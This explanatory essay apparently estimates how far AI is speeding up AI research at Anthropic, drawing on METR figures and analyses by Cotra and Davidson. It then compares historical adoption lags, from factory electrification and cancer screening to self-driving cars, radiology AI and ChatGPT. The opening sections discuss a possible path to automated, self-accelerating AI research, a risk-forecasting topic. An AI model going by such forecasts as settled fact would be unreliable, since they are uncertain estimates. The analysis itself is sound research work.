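Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises a report that METR's staff worked on from August 12 to October 29, drawing on about fifteen interviews and access to internal data. The central measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the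 data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR's overall judgement that the pace had about doubled applies only to well-specified tasks. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, AI adds about 0.7 times the old pace. That would make progress about 1.7 times as fast because of AI, roughly the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

Some of the public evidence supports the same conclusion. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be interpreted as showing a single jump, when the first Mythos model appeared, and otherwise no change of pace. The scores of unreleased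 models make that interpretation much harder to defend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump fits well if the pace also rose to 1.63 times its earlier rate.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that a pseudonymous blogger began in 2024, gives a rival explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI assistants for that, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025. The blogger suspects that Anthropic got the same one-off boost a year later. If so, its progress should now continue at the new rate instead of speeding up further.

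METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, about what we would expect if other companies had already had their boost. METR says the lower figure could also mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but thinks AI explains most of the current pace. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so outsiders lack the evidence to choose between these explanations.

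Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a document published in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

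### Why faster progress takes so much more labour

If AI has sped up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, it has raised researchers' productivity by far more than that. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in its report, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, and partly because researchers find methods that get more out of the same computing power. AI assistants speed up only the search for better methods.

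Suppose that computing power and better methods each normally supply half of the progress. If the pace doubles, a period that used to produce 2 units of progress now produces 4. Computing power still supplies 1 of them, so better methods must supply the other 3, and researchers have to find them three times as fast.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally, so output grows with the square root of their product. If the compute is unchanged, tripling the output takes 3² = 9 times the labour. She estimates that doubling the pace of progress takes 4 to 9 times the labour, and raises this to perhaps 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster.

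By the same calculation, making overall progress 1.7 times as fast would require methods to arrive 2.4 times as fast, which takes about 5.8 times the labour. Staff who are 1.7 times as productive would find methods only 1.3 times as fast (the square root of 1.7), and overall progress would speed up by about 15%. Cotra's comparison is with researchers who get ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring could not easily achieve the same effect, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

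How much labour it takes to speed up research depends heavily on how much experiments matter. If labour counts for 70% of research output and experiments for 30%, finding methods three times as fast takes about 5 times the labour. If the weights are reversed, it takes about 39 times the labour.

### Self-reported speed-ups

Anthropic's staff say informally that its internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's estimate. This agreement is only limited reassurance, because people are not good at judging their own speed. Developers in METR's productivity trials at first took 19% longer with AI, and METR's February 2026 update on the trials warned that such self-reports can be quite unreliable. METR's May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.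 Redwood Research raised similar doubts about an earlier figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asking what exactly the survey had asked and how long people had spent answering.

The amount of code produced is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't show on its own how much more research was finished. METR's July 2026 analysis showed that two very different situations could explain why Anthropic's staff were producing eight times as much code. AI might have made coding at least 23 times as fast, and researchers moved most of the time they saved to other work because extra code was worth little to them. Or AI might have sped up coding much less, and researchers wrote more because extra code was valuable.

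METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later, direct experiment, a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Each researcher was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The result doesn't depend on researchers' impressions of their own speed. But the pilot compared two AI models on one task with a measurable goal, so it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, or how much either helps researchers choose what to study.

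### Whether computing power will hold research back

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he says the first link now looks much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate improvement in AI recently brought a large increase in labour. Even if AI does all the labour, though, experiments will still need chips and time.

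He changed his mind much less about the second link, where computing power matters most. Progress has roughly doubled in speed without a shortage of chips holding it back, so he rejects the strong form of some economists' argument that extra labour would hardly help without more chips. But a shortage of computing power could still slow research later, and some of the best new methods may be discoverable only by training ever larger models. METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of the subject.

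Davidson concludes that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but he is still uncertain whether progress would then keep accelerating until AI far exceeds human ability. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast. The uncertainty about acceleration is the same as in the earlier toy model of hidden obstacles, where the wait depended mainly on whether each problem took less time than the last.

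### A model that missed what happened

In August, the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. Either something unlikely happened, the model was wrong, or METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model but reached no strong conclusions.

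Their February 2027 date comes from that same model. They ran it with many combinations of settings and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November. This is a sound way to learn from new evidence if the model's structure is right. If it isn't, the runs they kept may match the evidence for the wrong reasons and be a poor guide to later progress. The date also moved later when they required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May as well. Their straight-line extrapolations avoid this problem but assume that a year of unusually fast progress is a good guide to the next.

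METR's estimate could also be too high. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's pace were only 1.3 times the historical rate. If that is the pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.24. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, so much of the reason for moving SAR to 2027 would disappear. At the other end, a pace of 3 times the historical rate, with the same 80% share, would mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 2.6, and even the new dates might be too late.

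The weakest part of the forecast may be its assumption about AI's research taste. In the typical surviving run, this already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026. Yet in METR's tests, public models did not design a single evaluation that METR's staff found useful. Unreleased models may be better, and designing evaluations is only one kind of research, but it requires the kind of judgement that SAR would need. In its November 2026 summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR described a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable results, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic researchers told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though they saw signs that it soon might.

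## How long earlier technologies took to spread

Earlier technologies give some idea of how long people might take to put human-level AI to use, because historians can often date both an invention and its spread. In his presentation of the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan compares AI to the electrification of factories, which economists have long treated as the standard example of a powerful technology that took decades to yield its benefits.

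### Electric motors in American factories

Around 1990, many economists wondered why productivity was growing so slowly when firms were buying so many computers. Paul David answered in *Computer and Dynamo* by comparing the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. The light bulb dates from 1879, but only 3% of homes had electric lighting around 1900, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Factories adopted electric motors almost as slowly.

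*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the system that electric motors replaced. A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

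Edison began selling electricity in 1882, and a factory probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. At first, owners put a large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam some distance away, but the factory floor had not changed.

In the 1890s, some factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in total, and managers could switch off any section that had no work. Factories that did this typically used 20–25% less coal. But fuel for power was only 0.5–3% of the cost of production, so the saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

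The large gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work required, and cranes could use the space that belts had filled. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These claims came from enthusiasts speaking at engineering meetings, so the typical gain may have been smaller. Individual motors became the most common arrangement only after World War I.

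The effect then showed up in national statistics. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a shared cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

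These industries also shared a change in the labour market. The war and later legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers good reason to hire more carefully and waste less labour. David and Wright think the productivity boom needed both electricity and this change in the labour market, so the labour market partly explains the delay of nearly 40 years between Edison's power station and the boom.

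### Why factories were slow to change

A motor was worth much more in a factory built to take advantage of it. Owners needed a new layout, machines designed for motors and often a new building, which economists call complementary investments. For the machines, owners depended on manufacturers. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products for individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend.

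Old equipment was an even bigger obstacle. Suppose a steam-powered plant costs $10 to run for each item it makes. A new electric plant would cost $8 per item to run, plus $3 per item to pay for its construction. The owner of the steam plant should keep it, because $10 is less than $11. But someone with no plant has to pay for construction either way. If a steam plant costs as much to build, its total is $13 per item, so the electric plant is cheaper at $11.

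David and Wright argue that factories were slow to electrify before the 1920s largely because the old plants still worked, so replacing them wasn't profitable. The investment boom of that decade gave firms a reason to build new ones. Some owners waited much longer. In 1962, a shoe factory in Maine was still using an electric motor to turn its old line shafts.

Electricity also had to become cheaper. Steam turbines made large power stations more economical, and alternating current let them supply customers further away. The real price of power fell substantially around 1914–1917, and small firms that could not have afforded a generator could now buy power. In 1909, 64% of factories' motor capacity ran on electricity they generated themselves, but by 1919, 57% ran on electricity from utilities.

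Regulation affected how quickly electricity networks grew, and it did not always slow them down. American utilities came largely under state rather than town regulation, which made it easier to build regional networks. Britain had many small local suppliers until Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926. Most of the national grid went up between 1929 and 1933.

David and Wright argue that the new factories also needed workers who could read, do arithmetic and learn one routine after another, more than they needed workers with specific electrical skills. American high schools were producing many such workers in the 1920s. In Britain, the old apprenticeships were declining and nothing had replaced them. This may be one reason productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, although that was still three times its pre-war rate.

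Finally, owners discovered many of the benefits only by using the motors. An engineer at a motor manufacturer recalled that many factories bought electric drive because the company promised to cut their coal bills by 20–60%. They then found other savings that nobody had promised. Later adopters could copy what the pioneers had learned, which helps explain why British factories, despite starting late, were about as electrified as American ones by the end of the 1930s.

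### The productivity J-curve

Complementary investment can make productivity look worse before it looks better. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that the most important technologies need large "intangible and often unmeasured investments" (quoted in IWB Blog's *The Economic Impact of Historically Transformative Technologies*, 2019). Intangible investments have no physical form, as when a firm spends a year retraining its staff or finding a better way to organise production. Official statistics count the hours people spend on this but mostly leave out what those hours produce.

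A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each make one item a year. For two years, ten of them stop making items and redesign the production process. Once the new process is running, all 100 make items again, at 1.2 each a year.

| Period | Workers | Items made | Measured productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Two years of redesign | 100 | 90 | 0.9 |
| Afterwards | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |

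Measured productivity falls by 10% during the redesign, even though nobody is working less effectively. The firm is making 90 items and a better process, but the statistics include only the items. The later improvement is overstated, because the extra 20 items depend on an investment missing from the statistics. On a graph, the dip and the higher level that follows look like a J.

One firm's dip may not show up in national figures, because some firms are finishing their redesigns as others begin. The statistics are most misleading when many firms start investing at once.

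American manufacturing followed something like a J-curve in one measure, output per unit of capital. According to figures in Devine's article, it halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half in the following decade. Output per hour of labour rose throughout. But manufacturers were also buying a lot of ordinary machinery before 1919, so unmeasured investment may explain only part of the fall.

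The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss a technology just because productivity is low. But a technology of little value would also leave productivity low, and its supporters could keep saying that the gains were still to come. To tell the two cases apart, economists need separate evidence of the investment, such as the hours staff spend reorganising their work.

### Adoption lags across countries

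Electrification is a single case, and David chose it because it resembled the one he wanted to explain. Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Their 2008 draft gave an average of 47 years.

In this research, an adoption lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, which may be long before most people there use it. Researchers often lack a record of the arrival, so they infer the date from later use. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* illustrates this with landline phone calls relative to the size of the economy. The graphs for the United States, Japan, Malawi and several other countries have roughly the same shape, but some begin later and some are lower. The delay between graphs indicates when telephones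 arrived in each country, and the difference in height indicates how heavily each country used them.

By this standard, electric power reached the United States almost at once, yet American factories took another 35 years to get half their power from electric motors. The average of 45 years includes the countries that received each technology last, so it would be a poor guide to how soon an American invention reaches American firms.

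Lags have become shorter. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that differences between countries in their use of a technology had shrunk three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* added newer digital and energy technologies, for a total of 31, and found an average lag of 41 years in 139 countries. It also found that lags had declined over time. The drop in the average from 45 years to 41 isn't enough to show that decline, because the two studies cover different technologies and countries.

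Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that the gap between rich and poor countries had narrowed in how soon they received new technologies, but widened in how much they eventually used them. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* reports that developing economies used technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones.

### From medical research to practice

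The starting date is clearer in medicine than in most fields, because researchers can point to the study that first showed a practice worked. Khan, Chambers and Neta (2021), in *Revisiting time to translation*, tracked five ways of preventing or detecting cancer in the United States. They measured the time from each practice's landmark study to the year when at least half of the people who should have received it did.

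| Practice | Landmark study | Half of patients reached | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 1971 | 1992 | 21 years |
| Doctors' advice to quit smoking | 1979 | 1992 | 13 years |
| Bowel cancer screening | 1993 | 2008 | 15 years |
| Testing for HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer, alongside the smear test | 1999 | 2013 | 14 years |
| HPV vaccination | 2002 | 2016 | 14 years |

The average lag is 15 years. The true lag for advice on smoking may be shorter, because the earliest figure Khan and colleagues report is 51%, in 1992, and doctors may have passed 50% before then.

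Regulators account for only part of these delays. The US Food and Drug Administration approved both the HPV test and the vaccine about four years after the landmark studies, and each then took another ten years to reach half of patients. Advice on smoking needed no approval, but it may have taken as long as 13 years to reach half of patients. It passed that level four years before the first official guideline.

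Medical researchers often quote a lag of 17 years, from a review that Balas and Boren published in 2000. *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) objects that this number averages studies that defined the lag in different ways. Balas and Boren's own analysis of nine clinical procedures found that it took 15.6 years to get from the landmark study to 50% use. About six of those years passed before the finding reached reviews and textbooks.

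Thomson and colleagues also question the assumption that a shorter lag is always better. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some doctors and patients rushed to use ivermectin, an unproven treatment. A delay can be useful when it gives researchers time to find out whether something works.

### The logistic curve

Adoption often starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The usual formula for this is the logistic curve:

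share = 1/(1 + exp(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *t* is the year, *m* is the year when the share reaches 50%, and *k* sets how quickly the technology spreads. The odds, meaning the share that has adopted divided by the share that hasn't, equal exp(*k*(*t* − *m*)), so they grow by the same factor every year. At 10% adoption the odds are 1/9, and at 90% they are 9, which is 81 times as high. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4, so going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/*k* years.

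Factory electrification is a slow example. Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, gives the capacity of electric motors and of the engines and water wheels that drove machines directly. A curve with *k* = 0.14 and *m* = 1919 fits the electric share well up to 1929:

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 6% |
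| 1909 | 25% | 20% |
| 1919 | 53% | 50% |
| 1929 | 78% | 80% |
| 1939 | 86% | 94% |

With this value of *k*, going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/0.14, or about 31 years. The earlier rise from 1% to 10% takes about 17 years, so someone watching then could easily conclude that the technology was a failure. The curve fits less well at the end. In 1939 other sources still supplied 14% of factory power, more than twice the share the curve implies.

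HPV testing alongside the smear test spread faster than electricity. Khan and colleagues report that 5.2% of women in the recommended age group were receiving both tests in New Mexico in 2006, and that a study in another state found 60.8% in 2016. The odds rose from 0.055 to 1.55, a 28-fold increase in ten years, which gives a *k* of about 0.33. At that rate, use grows from 10% to 90% in about 13 years. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different states, but faster spread is plausible, since a clinic can add a test without rebuilding.

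Neither calculation guarantees that a technology will ever reach 90%. The formula assumes that everyone eventually adopts the technology, but mammography use stopped rising in 1998 and was at 73% twenty years later. The curve also works best for counting adopters. When Comin, Hobijn and Rovito instead measured how much each country used a technology, they found that its spread did not follow a logistic curve.

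### Limits of the historical record

The lag for electric motors varies by almost 20 years depending on the start date. Engineers ran an electric motor from a generator in 1873, a factory probably first used one in 1883, and Westinghouse began selling a practical alternating-current motor in 1892. Electric motors supplied half of factory power by about 1918, so the lag was about 45, 35 or 26 years.

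Historical samples also leave out most failures. Comin and Mestieri studied 25 major technologies, and a technology that never caught on would not have counted as major. All five of the cancer practices eventually reached half of patients. The averages therefore measure how long successful technologies took to spread and can't be used to estimate the chance that a new one will succeed.

The selection can exclude fast changes as well. Khan and colleagues had hoped to include cancer treatments, but data on their use were limited and the guidelines changed too quickly to track. Some treatments may have spread and become obsolete in less time than mammography took to reach half of women. Recent technologies can also seem to spread faster than they do, because the slow ones haven't finished spreading. If the data end in 2010, a technology invented in 1990 can't have a recorded lag of more than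 20 years.

Two technologies may also spread at the same rate for different reasons. David and Wright found that small motors spread through American factories between 1899 and 1914 at almost exactly the rate at which computers later spread among business equipment. They warn that this may be a coincidence, and that the future path of computers depended on decisions that firms and governments had not yet made. *Are We Living in the Middle of an Industrial Revolution?* (1997) goes further and advises against using the past to predict technological change at all. That seems too strict, since history at least shows which causes of delay to look for, but it is a fair warning against assuming that a new technology will take as long to spread as an earlier one did.

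A technology's effects can also lag behind its use. Electric motors supplied a quarter of factory power in 1909, but the productivity boom came only in the 1920s, when firms could build factories around them. But a technology can have a large effect without spreading widely. The atomic bomb changed world politics within weeks of its first test, though only a few countries have ever built one.

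## AI research results followed into use

Some AI systems now have histories long enough to compare with those of electric motors and cancer tests. Neural networks were already useful to banks 26 years before ChatGPT was released.

### Cheques and signatures

In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from US zip codes. When they excluded the roughly 9% of digits with the least certain classifications, the network misread about 1% of the rest.

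A cheque is harder to read because the software has to find the amount among the other writing, separate digits that touch and get every digit right. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), by LeCun, Léon Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Patrick Haffner, describes a system that could do this. Banks considered a machine worth buying if it could read half of all cheques with no more than 1% errors and leave the others to clerks. On a test of 646 business cheques, the system read 82% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%. The bank equipment company NCR had it running in several American banks from June 1996, seven years after the postal-code result. LeCun has estimated that it went on to read 10–20% of the country's cheques.

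The machine became useful much sooner because clerks could read the cheques it was likely to get wrong. It only had to identify those cheques and read the rest.

The same laboratory built a signature checker in 1993. A customer signed on an electronic pad, and a neural network turned the pen's movements into a list of numbers. A computer then compared this list with one from the customer's earlier signatures. The list took up only 80 bytes, so it could fit on the magnetic stripe of a credit card. In tests, the checker caught 80% of forgeries and accepted 95.5% of genuine signatures. It never became a product, because the banks chose PINs.

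The banks had good reason to choose PINs, because the checker would have turned away about one honest customer in 22, while anyone who remembers a PIN enters it correctly almost every time. A research result can work as promised and still lose to a cheaper alternative. The method outlasted the product, and developers later used pairs of matching networks to compare faces.

### Driverless cars

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. Modern development of self-driving vehicles began with races organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In March 2004 the best entry covered 7.3 miles of a 142-mile desert course. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, with Stanford's in first place. In 2007 six finished a course through a mock town with other traffic. Google hired several of the leading engineers and in 2009 started its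 own project, which became the company Waymo in 2016.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, ran Tesla's self-driving programme from 2017 to 2022. He told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that a friend on Google's self-driving project gave him a perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. He thought at the time that the technology was very close. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 and to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. It began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025.

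A year later Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). By the company's own analysis, over more than 270 million driverless miles its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports a smaller reduction and describes Waymo's record in Austin less favourably.

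Deaths are much harder to judge than injuries because they are so rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause deaths no more often than human drivers, whose rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of covering 275 million miles without a death is e⁻³, or about 5%, so a fleet that did so would be at least as safe as human drivers, with 95% confidence. Waymo had driven roughly that far in total by June 2026, about 21 years after the desert race. But Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and cars, so the older miles may be weak evidence about the present system.

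On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere but continued city rides. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It had also paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, then made corrections and began restoring them in late July. The cars had been using freeways in only five of Waymo's 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

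The suspension is compatible with the good crash figures. A car can be safer than a human driver on an average mile and still handle one unusual situation badly. A regulator may reasonably care more about that situation, especially if the first correction didn't work.

### The gap between a demonstration and a reliable product

One flawless ride is weak evidence that a self-driving car is safe, because even a fairly poor system will often complete a ride without error. A car that makes a serious mistake once every 100 miles on average still has about a 90% chance of making none on a 10-mile ride. Patel puts the human rate at about one mistake every 400,000 miles. The car would have to make 4,000 times fewer mistakes to match that, but a passenger on a 10-mile ride would hardly notice the improvement.

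Karpathy calls the work of closing this gap a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine. The second is 99% and the third is 99.9%. In his experience, each nine takes about as much work as the one before, even though it removes far fewer failures. He thinks his team at Tesla got through two or three in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months.

His rule gives delays of about the right length. A 4,000-fold improvement is 3.6 nines, because 10 to the power 3.6 is about 4,000. At Tesla's pace that takes six to nine years, which would be between 2020 and 2023 if we count from Karpathy's ride in 2014. Waymo's first public driverless service opened in 2020. But the starting rate of one mistake per 100 miles is invented, and Waymo may have worked at a different pace from Tesla, so this only checks whether the rule is plausible.

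The same gap appears in any job with many steps. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the job, it finishes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

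A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will usually impress an audience when a developer demonstrates it on a 10-step job. If a customer gives it a 100-step job, it will fail nearly two times in three. Each extra nine in the per-step success rate (99.9%, then 99.99%) lets the system do jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success.

This allows a rough comparison with the time horizons that METR measures. A tenfold increase in the horizon takes 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at one doubling every four months. The formula applies only loosely to AI agents, but if it held, they would recently have been gaining a nine in roughly half the time it took at Tesla. For a model with a 50% chance of finishing a 16-hour task, the formula gives an 18% chance of finishing a 40-hour one, while a curve fitted to METR's figures for Claude Mythos Preview gives 32%.

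One likely reason is that mistakes are concentrated in some jobs. A system that made no mistakes on nine jobs in ten, but got 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth, would still get 99% of steps right on average. It would finish 90% of 100-step jobs, compared with 37% if its mistakes were spread evenly. Users can get a lot done with such a system if they learn which jobs not to give it.

Mistakes also don't have to ruin a job. If software tests catch nine in ten errors and the system then fixes them, its effective success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9% without any improvement in the underlying model. Work that a computer can check may therefore become reliable much sooner than work that needs a person to judge it.

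Patel doubted that other uses of AI would take as long as driving. He suggested that much of the decade went into teaching cars to perceive the world and handle things like a stranger waving them down the road, and that newer models have much of that understanding from the start. Moving a model into a new profession might be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of that understanding the newer models already had, because language models still had many gaps. He also thought that mistakes in serious software could do as much harm as a crash, since one security flaw can expose the personal records of millions of people.

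He did agree that software has a large advantage over anything physical. Another copy of a model is cheap, while Waymo needs another car for every extra passenger it carries at the same time. In 2025 he didn't think Waymo's service was economical yet, and he noted that remote staff help the cars when they run into trouble. He will consider self-driving finished when people no longer need a driving licence, so he wouldn't say that it had been achieved in a decade.

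### Radiology and the sepsis alarm

In 2016, Hinton predicted that deep learning would outdo radiologists by 2021. The number of American radiologists rose 17% between 2014 and 2023, to 36,024. AI Forecast Ledger counts this rise against Hinton, though it began two years before he made his prediction. The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, which published the figures, projects that the number will grow by another 26% by 2055 and that the shortage of radiologists will persist.

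A 2020 survey by the American College of Radiology found that about 30% of radiologists used AI. In a 2024 survey of members of the European Society of Radiology, 48% did, compared with 20% in 2018. Radiologists who don't use AI may be less likely to answer a survey about it, so the true shares could be lower.

In Sweden, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned 80,000 women either to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to a system in which AI software sorted the scans by risk and sent most of them to a single radiologist. In the 2023 results, radiologists using the software found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. Screening suits software unusually well because every scan is checked for the same disease.

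Other scans can show many conditions. American regulators had authorised more than 700 AI products for radiology by 2025, but most of them look for only one condition or a few. A hospital that wants to cover everything a radiologist might notice would have to buy and test dozens of them. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, supervise scans and take legal responsibility for the report.

A model from Epic Systems, the largest supplier of hospital records software in the United States, met far less resistance. It estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat within hours. Epic developed it using records from three health systems covering 2013 to 2015. Hospitals that already ran Epic's software could switch it on, and hundreds did.

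Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the first large outside test of the model in June 2021, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Of the 38,455 hospital stays they studied, 2,552 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or two-thirds of the total. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it assigned the higher risk to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Epic had reported 76–83%.

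One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, so some of its apparent skill came from doctors who suspected sepsis before the model flagged it. Epic disputed the Michigan findings but later released a new version that hospitals can train on their own patients. The original spread quickly and was a success by the usual measures of adoption, even though it performed poorly.

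### From the transformer to ChatGPT

Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, in the June 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer processes all the words in a sentence at once instead of one after another, as earlier designs did, so developers can spread its training over many chips. The first version translated between languages. By October 2019, Google was using a transformer to interpret about one in ten English-language searches in the United States.

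ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, more than five years after the paper. Part of that time went into making models larger. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, wrote fluently, but it was built to continue a text and often didn't do what the user wanted. OpenAI then trained models on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of their output. In early 2022 it reported that raters preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger.

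After that, almost nothing slowed adoption, because people already had phones and computers, the chatbot was free, and a bad answer usually wasted only a few seconds. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within about two months. In October 2026 Karpathy guessed that one to two billion people occasionally used free chatbots, according to InternetUA's *Лише п’ять тисяч людей у світі знають справжню силу ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on his post.

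### Coding agents and Karpathy's change of mind

GitHub Copilot, the first widely used AI for programmers, suggested the next few lines while a person typed. A coding agent instead takes a whole task, edits the files, runs the program and tries again if something breaks. In October 2023, researchers at Princeton and elsewhere released SWE-bench, a test of real problems users had reported in software projects. The best model they tried solved 2% of them. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, as a preview in February 2025.

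Karpathy was using agents every day when he spoke to Patel that October, but still thought they were about a decade away from working like an employee or an intern. He said the problems felt tractable but difficult, and that he had spent 15 years watching people in AI predict things too early, though he had no detailed argument for the ten-year estimate.

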